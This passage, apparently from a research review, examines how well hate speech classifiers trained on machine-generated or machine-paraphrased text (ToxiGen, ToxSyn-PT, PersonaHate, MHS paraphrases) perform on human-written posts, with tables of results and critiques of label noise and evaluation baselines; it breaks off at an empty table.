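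Hate speech fits this condition badly. *To Jev or Not?* (2026) notes that DynaHate annotators sometimes made the smallest change to an existing text that would flip its correct label, such as replacing the group's name or negating a phrase. When a one-word edit reverses the label, the safe zones are tiny unless the classifier's internal representation places the two versions far apart. The BERT models' poor scores on HateCheck's negated sentences suggest that it often doesn't.

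### The image experiment

Odunlami and colleagues tested their theory on photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled images. They took 10,400 photos of four types of big cat and four types of bear, had a model write a caption for each, and gave the captions to four current image generators. This produced 32,200 images with the same content as the real ones. A classifier could still tell real from generated images almost perfectly, which suggests the two sets barely overlap.

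They then deliberately built a worst case by training a classifier on correctly labelled generated images and wrongly labelled real ones. The most extreme result had 0.5% error on generated images and 99.25% on real ones. Nobody would train a classifier this way by accident, but it shows that a near-perfect score on generated data doesn't guarantee that a classifier works on real data, so anyone who wants to rely on one has to test it on both.

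Ordinary training went much better. The researchers trained 90 networks from 14 design families on generated images alone. For each generator, networks with lower error on generated images also tended to have lower error on real ones. For the best generator, error on generated images accounted for 92% of the variation in real error (r² = 0.92). Generated test scores can therefore help in choosing between classifiers, but they don't give the size of the real error, because classifiers could rank the same way on both tests and all do 20 points worse on real images.

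Which data the generator misses also matters. In a simpler experiment with points on a plane, the researchers gradually moved the generated data away from the real data. When they moved it across the line that separates the classes, one class disappeared from the training data and the error jumped to the level of guessing. When they moved it along that line, the typical network still did much better than guessing even after the generated and real data no longer overlapped, although results varied widely from run to run. By analogy, leaving out one target group may hurt a classifier less than leaving out all politely worded hate, because that hate is closest to harmless text.

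### Does this carry over to hate speech?

The image experiment probably makes coverage look easier than it is for hate speech. Each generated image started from the caption of a real photo, so its content matched the photo's by design. This is closer to rewriting human posts than to generating new ones from a prompt, where the generator can miss whole topics.

The labels are also far less certain than labels for photos of bears, which people rarely dispute. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025) surveyed 135 hate speech datasets and found that 41 have their own definition of hate speech and 23 report none. Even under a single definition, label drift can be common, as it was for ToxiGen's toxic prompts. The theorems assume there is no such disagreement, so concept shift adds errors to those in the worked example.

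How much concept shift adds to the error is hard to measure. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove that the usual definition breaks down where the training and target data don't overlap, because it compares labels for the same input and no input is shared. They instead match each training example with nearby target examples and compare the labels of each pair. They tried this on enzyme data and images, and nobody appears to have applied it to generated hate speech.

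Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that performance on familiar and unfamiliar data usually rises together, with some exceptions. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that this relationship can reverse when many labels are wrong and the data contains misleading shortcuts. They trained more than 400 models on satellite images with corrupted labels, in which the region hinted at the answer. Among models that had memorised the training set, better accuracy on familiar data went with worse accuracy on new data. More training data didn't help, but stopping before the models memorised the wrong labels kept the correlation positive. Generated hate speech can have both problems, because label drift produces wrong labels and generation artifacts act as shortcuts.

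There is some evidence from text too. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) includes a test on CivilComments, a set of human-written forum comments labeled for toxicity. As the researchers fine-tuned a very small BERT model, its overall accuracy peaked at a different time from its accuracy on the hardest combination of group and label, so no single version of the model was best on both. The conflict almost vanished when they trained only a simple layer on top of a frozen BERT.

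Hate speech classifiers built on BERT or RoBERTa start from pretrained weights, while the 90 image networks started from random ones. The classifiers may therefore handle human posts that the generator never covered better than the image networks would handle unfamiliar photos. The theorems don't settle this, because it depends on what the classifier learned before training on generated text.

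## Experiments that train on text generated from prompts

Several teams have had a language model write hateful and harmless statements, trained a classifier on them, and tested it on posts written by people. The classifiers did better than chance on most human datasets, but nearly always did worse there than on machine-written test data. It is hard to say how much of the drop comes from training on generated text, because most teams didn't train the same classifier on human posts for comparison.

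### ToxiGen

GPT-3 generated all 274,186 statements in ToxiGen, a 2022 dataset about 13 minority groups. To keep classifiers from treating group names as signs of hate, Hartvigsen and colleagues collected about as many harmless as hateful statements for each group. They started with human-written example sentences for the prompts, taking harmless ones from blogs and news articles and hateful ones from hate forums and Reddit. Only about 2% of the generated statements contain a swear word or slur, so almost all of the hate is implicit.

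A second method, meant to give harder cases, produced 14,174 of the statements, about 5%. While GPT-3 wrote a sentence, a toxicity classifier scored the candidate wordings, and the method favoured those the classifier was likely to get wrong. The classifier was a version of HateBERT, a BERT model with extra training on abusive text.

For the main training experiment, Hartvigsen and colleagues fine-tuned two existing classifiers, HateBERT and a RoBERTa model, on equal numbers of ordinary and harder statements. Since there are only 14,174 harder statements, the training set had at most about 28,000 statements, a tenth of ToxiGen. The table shows the AUC before and after fine-tuning.

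| Test set | Who wrote it | HateBERT before | HateBERT after | RoBERTa before | RoBERTa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Frames | People | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | People | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| DynaHate | People | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| ToxiGen test set | GPT-3 | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

Every score rose, but the gains were much smaller on human text than on GPT-3's text. HateBERT gained 0.07 to 0.19 on the human datasets and 0.39 on the ToxiGen test set. RoBERTa gained 0.05 to 0.09 on the human datasets and 0.36 on ToxiGen. After training, HateBERT averaged 0.68 on human text, so it ranked a toxic text above a harmless one about two times in three.

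Both classifiers also scored very low before fine-tuning. On DynaHate they did slightly worse than guessing, probably because its annotators wrote their texts to fool a RoBERTa classifier. Almost any relevant training data is likely to help a classifier that starts near 0.5. Hartvigsen and colleagues didn't fine-tune the same two models on 28,000 human posts, so their results show that GPT-3's statements were better than no further training, but not whether they were as good as human ones.

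The ToxiGen test set makes the gain from training on generated text look larger than it is. Some of its statements are harder ones that a version of HateBERT helped to select. Before fine-tuning, HateBERT had an AUC of 0.72 on the ordinary test statements and 0.44 on the harder ones. Fine-tuning partly reduced this weakness, which the researchers had deliberately built the test around.

They also trained HateBERT on one kind of statement and tested it on the other. Trained on ordinary statements, it scored 0.95 on ordinary test statements and 0.80 on harder ones. Trained on harder statements, it scored 1.00 on harder ones and 0.80 on ordinary ones. The generator and the target groups were the same throughout, so changing only the method of choosing words lowered the score by 0.15 to 0.20. The perfect 1.00 is suspicious, since all three human raters agreed on only 55% of the test statements.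 HateBERT had probably learned some artifacts of how the text was generated, which would not help it on human posts.

The harder statements weren't better training data for human text. HateBERT averaged 0.60 on the three human datasets after training on only the harder statements and 0.62 after training on the same number of ordinary ones. Training on both raised the average to 0.68, but it also doubled the size of the training set, so the gain may come from size, variety or both.

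### How many of ToxiGen's labels are wrong

Hartvigsen and colleagues trained the classifiers on the prompt labels, which they checked twice. In the smaller check, with 62 toxic prompts, raters agreed with 67.7% of the toxic labels on ordinary statements but only 40.3% on the harder ones. This makes sense because the second method pushed the harder statements towards wording that a classifier would accept, which sometimes removed all hostility.

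The larger check gave the opposite order. Raters labelled 8,960 randomly chosen training statements. Among those from toxic prompts, they judged 57.9% of the ordinary statements and 66.9% of the harder ones to be toxic. A percentage based on 62 prompts can easily be off by ten points or more, so the larger check is more reliable. Both checks confirmed at least 90% of the labels on statements from harmless prompts.

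Ordinary statements make up 95% of ToxiGen. If 42% of their toxic labels and 10% of their harmless labels are wrong, about a quarter of the labels in the dataset are wrong. Most of these errors are acceptable or ambiguous statements about a minority group that were labelled toxic. They can teach a classifier to associate mentions of minority groups with toxicity, which ToxiGen was supposed to correct. As a partial fix, Hartvigsen and colleagues later fine-tuned a RoBERTa model on the 8,960 human-labelled statements and published the model's labels for the full dataset.

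Label drift can't explain most of the gap between generated and human tests, though. HateBERT trained on the noisy prompt labels but still scored 0.96 on the ToxiGen test set, which people had labelled. It had evidently learned to distinguish toxic from harmless text written by GPT-3, but that ability only partly carried over to human writing.

### The same model trained on human text

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification*, made the comparison that ToxiGen lacks, although none of their ten tasks was hate speech detection. For each task, they trained BERT and RoBERTa on human-written data and on the same amount of text from GPT-3.5-Turbo, then tested each model on human-written text. They generated the text in two ways, from instructions alone and with a few human examples drawn from a tenth of the human training data.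 The table shows BERT's macro-F1 on six of the tasks.

| Task | Trained on human text | Generated from instructions | Generated with human examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 95.3 | 89.3 | 91.5 |
| Spam text messages | 97.2 | 93.8 | 94.3 |
| Emotion on Reddit | 93.7 | 72.7 | 81.9 |
| Irony in tweets | 72.2 | 63.4 | 81.5 |
| Humour | 97.0 | 56.0 | 86.9 |
| Sarcasm in headlines | 89.9 | 51.1 | 63.6 |

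Training on generated text hurt BERT more on subjective tasks than on objective ones. Li and colleagues ranked the tasks by asking 54 crowd workers which of two tasks depended less on personal interpretation. When BERT trained on text generated from instructions alone instead of human text, it lost an average of 5.5 points on the four most objective tasks and 27.4 on the six most subjective. Adding human examples to the prompts cut these losses to about 4 and 11 points, and on irony BERT did better when trained on the generated text than on human text.

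Hate speech detection probably belongs with the subjective tasks, because three raters agreed fully on barely half of ToxiGen's test statements, and many of the human datasets have low agreement too. Li and colleagues also found that, within eight of the ten tasks, BERT trained on generated text was more accurate on the texts that annotators agreed about. This tendency was weaker in classifiers trained on human text.

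They suggest two reasons. One is that GPT-3.5's texts were less varied than human ones, especially on the subjective tasks. A model writing jokes or sarcastic headlines may repeat a few types, leaving the others out of the classifier's training data. The other is that the "correct" label for a subjective text is often the majority vote of a particular group of annotators, and the generator has no information about how that group would vote.

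The comparison favors human text because Li and colleagues trained and tested the human-data classifiers on the same dataset, but tested the generated-data classifiers on a dataset they weren't trained on. Some of the 27-point loss is therefore the usual drop from changing datasets, and the human examples may have helped partly by showing GPT-3.5 what the test dataset looked like.

GPT-3.5 is also an old generator, and Li and colleagues warned that their results might not hold for better ones. Two years later, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) still had a problem with narrow output when they used Llama 3 and Qwen to make training data for models that rewrite toxic text politely (*So let's replace this phrase with insult*).

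### A Portuguese classifier with no human training posts

HateBERT and its RoBERTa counterpart had already been trained on abusive language before they were trained on ToxiGen. In *ToxSyn-PT*, Brito, Dollis and colleagues (2025) instead started with BERTimbau, a general-purpose BERT for Portuguese, and trained it only on generated hate speech. They wrote 160 sentences about Black people and women by hand, then used GPT-4o mini to expand these into 53,274 sentences covering nine minority groups, through several rounds of generating and paraphrasing. The table gives BERTimbau's AUC and its macro-recall, which is the average of its recall on toxic and on harmless texts. Guessing would give 0.50 on either measure.

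| Test set | Source | AUC | Macro-recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateBR | Instagram comments | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| TuPy-E | Social media, several datasets merged | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| ToLD-BR | Tweets | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| OLID-BR | Social media | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| ToxiGen | GPT-3 statements in translation | 0.77 | 0.69 |

The classifier is barely better than guessing on two of the four human datasets, although Brito and colleagues describe the results as robust generalisation. TuPy-E also contains the HateBR comments, so part of its score of 0.63 may come from the dataset that the classifier handles best.

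A mismatch in definitions probably explains some of the failure. The toxic training sentences all attack minority groups, so the classifier never saw a personal insult labelled toxic, but the test datasets include many insults that don't target a group. When Brito and colleagues tested whether classifiers could recognise attacks on a specific group, the average AUC on Portuguese social media posts was 0.73. That task is easier in one respect, because the group's name is a strong clue.

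The labels are another possible cause. In the paraphrasing rounds, GPT-4o mini turned toxic sentences into harmless ones and the other way round, and Brito and colleagues acknowledge that some of the "detoxified" sentences remain ambiguous. They left large-scale human checking for later. They also didn't train BERTimbau on one Portuguese human dataset and test it on the others, so it's unclear whether 0.54 on ToLD-BR is a bad score or a typical one for a classifier trained on a different dataset.

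### PersonaHate's eight generators and six judges

PersonaHate, from November 2026, is the most thorough experiment so far. Zhang and colleagues designed it to address two weaknesses of earlier generated data, narrow output and unreliable labels. To make the text more varied, they used eight generators and 2,285 descriptions of imagined speakers. They took the labels from a vote of six models instead of from the prompts, which asked for both positive and negative opinions about each group.

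The dataset is "fully synthetic" in that a model wrote every training sentence, but real hateful posts influenced the content through the speaker descriptions. GPT-4o wrote 1,285 of the 2,285 descriptions from hateful posts on 4chan's politics board, describing the sort of person who would write each post. The other 1,000 came from a general collection. The 4chan posts themselves are not in the training data, but the attitudes and preoccupations they express are. The descriptions based on these posts led to hateful text about three times as often as the general ones.

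The vote labelled 13.9% of the 791,283 texts hateful. Zhang and colleagues then sampled up to 1,000 hateful and 1,000 harmless texts per group, which gave them a balanced training set of 67,452 texts. As in ToxiGen, balancing each group prevents a classifier from using the group's name as a shortcut for predicting hate.

Balancing the sample doesn't remove every artifact. The three commercial generators wrote about 23% of all the harmless texts but only about 5% of the hateful ones, because they refused more often and wrote milder text when they complied. If the balanced sample has a similar mix, the polished style of a commercial model is a weak sign that a text is harmless. A classifier could learn to rely on that style, which would not help it classify tweets.

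The labels are better than ToxiGen's but still noisy. When human annotators checked 400 texts, the six-model vote matched them on 276 of the 281 texts they agreed on. On the other 119, it matched their majority only about 60% of the time. Texts that got two or three "hateful" votes from the models also counted as harmless, and they make up about one in eight of the harmless texts. A classifier trained on this set should therefore learn clear cases well and borderline cases badly.

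### Training from scratch on PersonaHate

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned four general-purpose models on the 67,452 texts and tested them on three human-written datasets (HateXplain, Davidson and MHS) and on HateBenchSet, the machine-written test set from *HateBench*. The table compares the F1 scores of three of these models with those of detectors trained on human-written text and of a large model given only a prompt. The last column averages the scores on the three human-written datasets, which Zhang and colleagues don't do.

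| Model | Trained on | HateBenchSet | HateXplain | Davidson | MHS | Human average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | PersonaHate | 86.9 | 64.5 | 74.3 | 67.8 | 68.9 |
| Detoxify (BERT) | Human comments | 75.4 | 63.5 | 73.6 | 71.8 | 69.6 |
| RoBERTa | PersonaHate | 87.1 | 66.7 | 74.7 | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| Detoxify (RoBERTa) | Human comments | 78.1 | 63.7 | 71.9 | 71.8 | 69.1 |
| LFTW-RoBERTa | DynaHate | 79.4 | 72.4 | 82.3 | 66.7 | 73.8 |
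| DeBERTa-v3 | PersonaHate | 88.9 | 71.3 | 78.8 | 70.9 | 73.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Prompt only | 89.1 | 79.1 | 83.9 | 72.3 | 78.4 |

DeBERTa-v3, the best of the four, scores 88.9 on the machine-written HateBenchSet and 10 to 18 points lower on each human dataset. The high score is partly to be expected, because HateBenchSet covers the same 34 groups as the training data. But the six models that wrote HateBenchSet, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, are not among the eight that generated PersonaHate. The classifier therefore learned something about machine-written hate in general, not just patterns specific to those eight models.

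The BERT and RoBERTa rows come closest to a fair comparison between generated and human training data. Detoxify uses the same kinds of model, fine-tuned on human comments from a source unrelated to the three test datasets. On human posts, BERT trained on PersonaHate scores 0.7 points lower than Detoxify's version, and RoBERTa scores 1.3 points higher. Generated text therefore worked about as well as human comments from another source. LFTW-RoBERTa, which was trained on DynaHate, scores 3.4 points higher than the PersonaHate version of RoBERTa. On HateBenchSet, the PersonaHate models score 8 to 12 points higher in all of these comparisons.

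The comparison is rough because Detoxify learned to detect toxicity in general, which puts it at a disadvantage on a test of hate speech, and because the models differ in their training settings and amount of training data. Zhang and colleagues could have resolved this by fine-tuning DeBERTa-v3 on texts such as those in DynaHate and testing it in the same way, but they don't report doing so.

The prompted Llama model is an even stronger baseline. On HateBenchSet, the generated test, DeBERTa-v3 is only 0.2 points behind Llama 3.1 70B, which has almost 400 times as many parameters. On the human datasets it is 4.8 points behind. Averaging over all four tests gives a gap of 3.6 points, which understates the gap on human posts. A team that can afford to run the large model on every post would do better with a prompt than with a classifier trained on PersonaHate, though DeBERTa-v3 is faster.

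Some of the scores on human-written posts also look better than they are. After Zhang and colleagues removed the offensive posts from HateXplain, about 43% of the rest were hateful, so a program that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 60. DeBERTa-v3 scored 71.3, about 11 points above that, and the fourth model, XLM-RoBERTa, scored 57.3, which is below it. On Davidson, where about a quarter of the remaining tweets are hateful, flagging everything would score about 41, and DeBERTa-v3 scored 38 points higher.

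### What the judges knew about HateXplain

HateXplain is not a fully independent test for PersonaHate, because Zhang and colleagues used it to choose how many of the six judges must call a text hateful. They ran the judges on HateXplain and chose four votes, which gave an F1 of 82.1, compared with 79.4 for three and 80.4 for five. The training labels therefore follow a threshold that fits HateXplain's annotators slightly better than the alternatives.

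The effect is probably small, since the HateXplain posts were used only to pick one of four settings, not for training. Even with this help, the trained classifier falls furthest behind its judges on HateXplain. The six-model vote scores 82.1 there, while DeBERTa-v3, which learned from that vote, scores 71.3. GPT-4o mini, one of the judges, scores 79.3.

The gap nearly disappears on the other two human datasets. GPT-4o mini scores 80.4 on Davidson and 70.1 on MHS, and DeBERTa-v3 scores 78.8 and 70.9. On MHS, the main limit seems to be that the judges' standard for hate differs from the annotators', so better generated text wouldn't help much. On HateXplain, the judges detect hate that the small classifier misses, so the problem is more likely to be the training text or the classifier's size.

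### Adding PersonaHate to existing detectors

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned the existing detectors Detoxify, LFTW-RoBERTa and Cardiff-RoBERTa, along with several general-purpose language models, on PersonaHate. All of them improved on average. The published averages include the machine-written test, but the paper also gives scores for each dataset, so the gains on the human datasets can be calculated separately.

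| Model | Gain on HateBenchSet | Gain on all four tests, as published | Gain on the three human datasets, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify-BERT | +11.4 | +4.3 | +2.0 |
| Detoxify-RoBERTa | +9.0 | +2.7 | +0.7 |
| LFTW-RoBERTa | +8.4 | +2.1 | 0.0 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | +4.4 | +0.5 | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +7.5 | +7.7 | +7.7 |

For the four detectors already trained on human hate speech, most or all of the published gain comes from the machine-written test. Detoxify-BERT gains 2 points on human posts, mainly on Davidson, and loses a point on MHS. LFTW-RoBERTa gains 4 points on MHS but loses a total of 4 on the other two human test sets. Zhang and colleagues report that all the average gains are statistically significant. Their test compares repeated training runs, so it shows that the gains aren't due to chance in training but can't show that they apply to human posts.

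Cardiff-RoBERTa's drop comes entirely from the Davidson dataset, where its score fell from 90.8 to 84.6. It gained a little on HateXplain and MHS. Its original training data included Davidson, so fine-tuning on PersonaHate most likely erased some of what it had learned about how Davidson's annotators labelled tweets. A detector trained on a platform's own moderators' decisions could lose some of what it learned in the same way.

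The language models gained much more. Llama 3.1 8B improved by 7.7 points on human posts, and smaller models improved far more because they started low. The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 rose from an average of 37 to 76 on the three human datasets. It had no earlier training in hate speech detection, so much of this gain may come from learning how to interpret the question and how often to answer yes. It could have learned the same things from human-labelled posts, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test that.

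Even the best of these fine-tuned models, at about 76 on human posts, stays 2 points below Llama 3.1 70B with only a prompt.

### Variety against quantity

Zhang and colleagues trained DeBERTa-v3 on training sets of equal size that differed only in the number of generators and target groups, to check whether PersonaHate's results come from its size alone. The table shows F1 on the human datasets.

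| Generators | Groups | Texts | HateXplain | Davidson | MHS | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2,000 | 63.7 | 48.5 | 62.2 | 58.1 |
| 8 | 1 | 2,000 | 69.6 | 62.4 | 65.6 | 65.9 |
| 8 | 34 | 2,000 | 67.8 | 66.9 | 68.4 | 67.7 |
| 1 | 5 | 10,000 | 69.7 | 67.8 | 64.5 | 67.3 |
| 1 | 34 | 10,000 | 69.7 | 72.8 | 67.9 | 70.1 |
| 8 | 5 | 10,000 | 71.7 | 76.1 | 69.1 | 72.3 |

Using eight generators instead of one made the biggest difference. It raised the average score on human posts by almost 8 points with 2,000 texts about a single group, and by 5 points with 10,000 texts about five groups. This fits the worry that text from one language model effectively has one author. A varied set of 2,000 texts also did as well as 10,000 texts about five groups from one generator.

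Zhang and colleagues report inconsistent figures for this experiment. For the three sets of 2,000 texts, their table gives four-test averages of 64.5, 70.8 and 72.6, while their discussion gives 67.6, 68.9 and 69.3, which implies a much smaller benefit from variety. The table is more likely to be right because it matches the paper's significance tests. In one of these tests, Zhang and colleagues attribute 10.2 points to wider group coverage, but that is exactly the difference between the set of 2,000 texts about one group and the set of 10,000 texts about 34 groups. The larger set has five times as many texts, so the 10.2 points measure the effect of size as well as coverage.

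Larger training sets brought little or no improvement. With 20,000 texts about ten groups, written by eight generators, the average on human posts was 69.3, 3 points lower than with 10,000 texts about five groups. With all 67,452 texts it was 73.6, roughly 1 point higher than with the best set of 10,000. The choice of groups probably matters, and chance may shift the results by a point or two.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the best way to improve detection for a neglected group is to add more data on that group. They took twelve groups that a small Qwen model handled badly and trained a separate model for each on about 2,000 texts about that group. The separate models averaged an F1 of 55.6, while one model trained on all 34 groups averaged 79.9. The single model had more than thirty times as much data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on a variety of groups.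 All of these scores are for HateBenchSet, which is machine-written, and a classifier that recognises machine-written hate against disabled people may still miss hate against them written by people.

### Hate about new topics

New events produce new hate speech long before anyone has collected and labelled a dataset about it, but a team can generate such a dataset in a day. Zhang and colleagues tried this on the six topics of New-Wave Hate, which include masks, vaccines and the war in Ukraine. They generated texts about the topics, had the six judges label them, and kept 540, half of them hateful.

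Fine-tuning on these 540 texts raised Llama 3.1 8B's F1 on New-Wave Hate from 61.0 to 76.7, Cardiff-RoBERTa's from 61.1 to 72.7, and LFTW-RoBERTa's from 63.2 to 69.9. GPT-4o mini, the best of the commercial models that received only a prompt, reached 69.8. Llama's biggest lead over GPT-4o mini was on masks, 70.4 against 39.0. Llama trailed on anti-Asian hate and the Ukraine war, the two topics where GPT-4o mini did well.

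This is the strongest result for generated training data in any of these experiments, because 540 texts is very few and the alternative is often no training data at all. But it isn't clear what the classifiers learned from them. On some of these topics, the commercial models failed mainly by missing hateful posts. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, caught only 3% of the hateful posts about masks. As with the older datasets, the cause may be a definition of hate that leaves out people who wear masks. A few hundred texts with attacks on mask wearers labeled as hateful would correct that, and so might a sentence in the prompt explaining the rule.

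Training on a set in which half the posts are hateful can also make a classifier more likely to flag any post, which raises F1 when its main error is missing hateful posts. Zhang and colleagues report F1 for each topic but not how many harmless posts about masks or vaccines the adapted classifiers flagged. They also don't compare these classifiers with the same models trained on the general PersonaHate set or on 540 human posts about the same topics. The first comparison would show whether the new topics mattered, and the second whether a team that could label 540 real posts should do that instead.

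## Experiments that train on machine rewrites of human posts

A model that writes hate speech from a prompt has to supply the topic, the target and the opinion, and it can miss whole kinds of hate. Researchers can instead give the model a real post and ask for the same message in other words. The model then supplies only the wording, while the topic comes from the human post and the label from the annotators who judged it. In theory, the rewrites should cover the same subjects as the human posts in the same proportions, and their labels should follow the same annotation rules.

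Rewriting needs labelled human posts to start from, so it can't help a team that has none. Researchers have used it to make classifiers less dependent on one dataset's wording and to replace posts they aren't allowed to share.

### Paraphrasing 30,000 posts

Casula and colleagues had three open-weight models from 2023 paraphrase the same 30,132 MHS posts, 26% of them hateful. Discarding malformed outputs and near-copies left 28,000 to 29,000 paraphrases per model. They trained RoBERTa Large five times on each set and averaged the results.

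The three test sets are all human-written. The first is 3,524 held-back MHS posts, a same-source test for classifiers trained on the original posts and close to one for those trained on the paraphrases. The others are HateCheck and Multi-Domain Agreement (MDA), a dataset of tweets about Black Lives Matter, Covid-19 and the 2020 US election, labelled offensive or not. The table shows macro-F1. The row for random word edits comes from Casula's thesis, which adds as a control the original posts with a few words swapped, inserted, deleted or replaced by synonyms.

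| Training text | MHS | MDA | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 0.811 | 0.507 | 0.386 |
| Originals with random word edits | 0.813 | 0.531 | 0.405 |
| Llama 2 7B paraphrases | 0.769 | 0.675 | 0.603 |
| Mistral 7B paraphrases | 0.772 | 0.684 | 0.665 |
| Mixtral 8x7B paraphrases | 0.754 | 0.687 | 0.665 |
| Originals + Llama 2 paraphrases | 0.809 | 0.583 | 0.558 |
| Originals + Mistral paraphrases | 0.812 | 0.587 | 0.609 |
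| Originals + Mixtral paraphrases | 0.811 | 0.593 | 0.619 |

Training on paraphrases alone lowered scores by 4 to 6 points on MHS but raised them by 17 to 18 on MDA and 22 to 28 on HateCheck. Scores varied by less than 3 points between runs, so chance can't explain gains this large. The random word edits raised scores by only about 2 points on each cross-dataset test, so small changes to a post's wording aren't enough to produce such large gains. Training on originals and Mixtral paraphrases together kept the full MHS score, about half of the MDA gain and more than 80% of the HateCheck gain.

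Two smaller classifiers, RoBERTa Base and DeBERTa, showed the same pattern but lost more on MHS. For example, training DeBERTa on Mixtral's paraphrases instead of the original posts lowered its score on MHS from 0.809 to 0.710 and raised its score on MDA from 0.522 to 0.697.

The MDA scores are good for a classifier trained without any MDA tweets. In a separate experiment, Casula trained RoBERTa Large on 2,161 MDA tweets and got 0.779. Training on Mixtral's paraphrases of MHS posts therefore closed about two thirds of the gap between training on the MHS originals and training on MDA tweets.

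### How low the HateCheck scores started

The HateCheck gain is less impressive than it looks because the classifiers trained on the original posts did worse there than a program that calls every sentence hateful. Such a program gets a macro-F1 of 0.41, while RoBERTa Large scored 0.386 and the two smaller classifiers scored 0.314 and 0.347.

These classifiers probably failed by labeling almost everything harmless. When Casula trained RoBERTa Large on a smaller set of 3,013 MHS posts, the model's F1 on HateCheck's hateful sentences was 0.206, which means it caught only about 12% of them.

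Flagging sentences at random, at whatever rate works best, gives a macro-F1 of about 0.50. The classifiers trained on Mistral and Mixtral paraphrases score 0.665, well above that, so they learned something that separates hateful from harmless sentences. But about 0.11 of the 0.28 gain only brings the classifier up to the level of random guessing.

### What happened when the researchers filtered the labels

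Casula and colleagues also filtered the paraphrases with a classifier trained on the original MHS posts. The next table shows RoBERTa Large's scores after training only on the paraphrases that remained.

| Training text | Share hateful | MHS | MDA | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 26% | 0.811 | 0.507 | 0.386 |
| Llama 2 paraphrases, filtered | 2% | 0.805 | 0.539 | 0.346 |
| Mistral paraphrases, filtered | 4% | 0.808 | 0.526 | 0.371 |
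| Mixtral paraphrases, filtered | 3% | 0.802 | 0.525 | 0.364 |

The filter removed roughly nine in ten of the hateful paraphrases and almost none of the harmless ones. Mixtral's hateful texts fell from about 7,600 to about 670. Casula and colleagues were surprised that classifiers trained on such an imbalanced set did nearly as well on MHS as those trained on the original posts. But the cross-dataset gains disappeared, and all three HateCheck scores fell back below 0.41.

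Both results make sense if filtering trains the new classifier to imitate the original one. The filter keeps only paraphrases whose labels match the original classifier's predictions, so the new classifier also learns the original's weaknesses. The few hateful paraphrases that remain are probably those that kept their open abuse, and a classifier can learn to spot open abuse from several hundred examples.

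Some of the filter's rejections were justified. Two annotators checked samples by hand and found that many hateful posts were no longer hateful after a model paraphrased them. The unfiltered training sets therefore contained thousands of wrong labels, but classifiers trained on them still did better on other datasets. A team that judged the filter only by the MHS score would have kept it and missed this improvement.

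### Broken shortcuts or a lower bar

Casula and colleagues suggest that paraphrasing breaks the shortcuts classifiers learn from posts collected by keyword. Paraphrases replace many of the keywords, so the classifier has to rely on other features. HateCheck fits this explanation, since Casula notes that its sentences mostly name groups neutrally, while hateful MHS posts often use slurs. A classifier that relies on slurs will therefore miss most of HateCheck's hateful sentences.

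A simpler possibility is that when a model softens a hateful post but the label stays hateful, the classifier learns that mild text can be hateful and flags more posts of every kind. The published scores support this. Casula and colleagues report two F1 scores for each classifier on MHS, one for the hateful class and one averaged over both classes. These scores imply each classifier's precision and recall if 26% of the test posts are hateful, as in the whole dataset.

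| RoBERTa Large trained on | Posts flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 25% | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Mixtral paraphrases | 40% | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral paraphrases, filtered | 26% | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Originals + Mixtral paraphrases | 28% | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The classifier trained on unfiltered paraphrases flagged 40% of the posts and wrongly flagged about 24% of the harmless ones, compared with 9% for the classifier trained on the originals. Flagging more hurts performance on MHS but helps on HateCheck and MDA. Most HateCheck sentences are hateful, and the classifier trained on the originals missed nearly all of the hateful ones. MDA's annotators labelled offensive tweets, a broader category than hate, so a classifier with a strict standard misses many of them.

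Both explanations could be true. An easy way to separate them would be to lower the cut-off of the classifier trained on the originals until it also flags 40% of MHS posts, and then test it on MDA and HateCheck. If its scores rose as much as the paraphrase-trained classifier's did, training on paraphrases would have done little more than make a classifier flag more posts. Reporting AUC, which doesn't depend on the cut-off, would answer the same question. Separate scores for HateCheck's harmless sentences would also help, because a classifier that treats neutral group names as signs of hate would do badly on them. Casula and colleagues give only one score for the whole of HateCheck.

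Testing the shortcut explanation directly would take paired rewrites that differ in one feature. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) has a suitable design. It used a Claude Sonnet model to paraphrase each online comment twice, with the same instructions about meaning and rudeness, but one version kept the word "you" and the other referred to the person in the third person. Any consistent difference in how toxic the two versions seem should come from the pronoun. For hate speech, one version could keep the original keyword and the other could replace it with a neutral name for the group. If rewrites help by breaking shortcuts, only training on the second version should improve cross-dataset scores.

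*Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (2025) offers some indirect support. The researchers observed that a particular insult often appears with a particular group, so a classifier may miss the insult when someone aims it at another group. They used language models to write posts that combine expressions and groups more evenly. Training on these posts helped classifiers recognise unfamiliar combinations without hurting scores on familiar data. This is evidence that machine text can weaken shortcuts if someone designs it to do so. An ordinary paraphrase is less controlled and may remove one shortcut while adding another.

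### Rewriting posts in order to share them

In *Don't Augment, Rewrite?*, Casula, Leonardelli and Tonelli (2024) instead wanted to make datasets that researchers can publish in full. Removing usernames from real posts doesn't protect the people who wrote them, since anyone can paste a post into a search engine and find its author. Rewritten posts might avoid this problem.

They had Llama 2 Chat 7B rewrite posts from MDA and MHS in two styles, plain paraphrase and more informal language. Each rewrite inherited the label of its original post. They produced at least nine rewrites of each post in each style, removed near-copies and any rewrite that a classifier trained on the original posts labeled differently, and picked one of the rest at random. Casula's thesis gives the macro-F1 of RoBERTa Large trained on each version.

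| Training text | Texts | MDA | MHS | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
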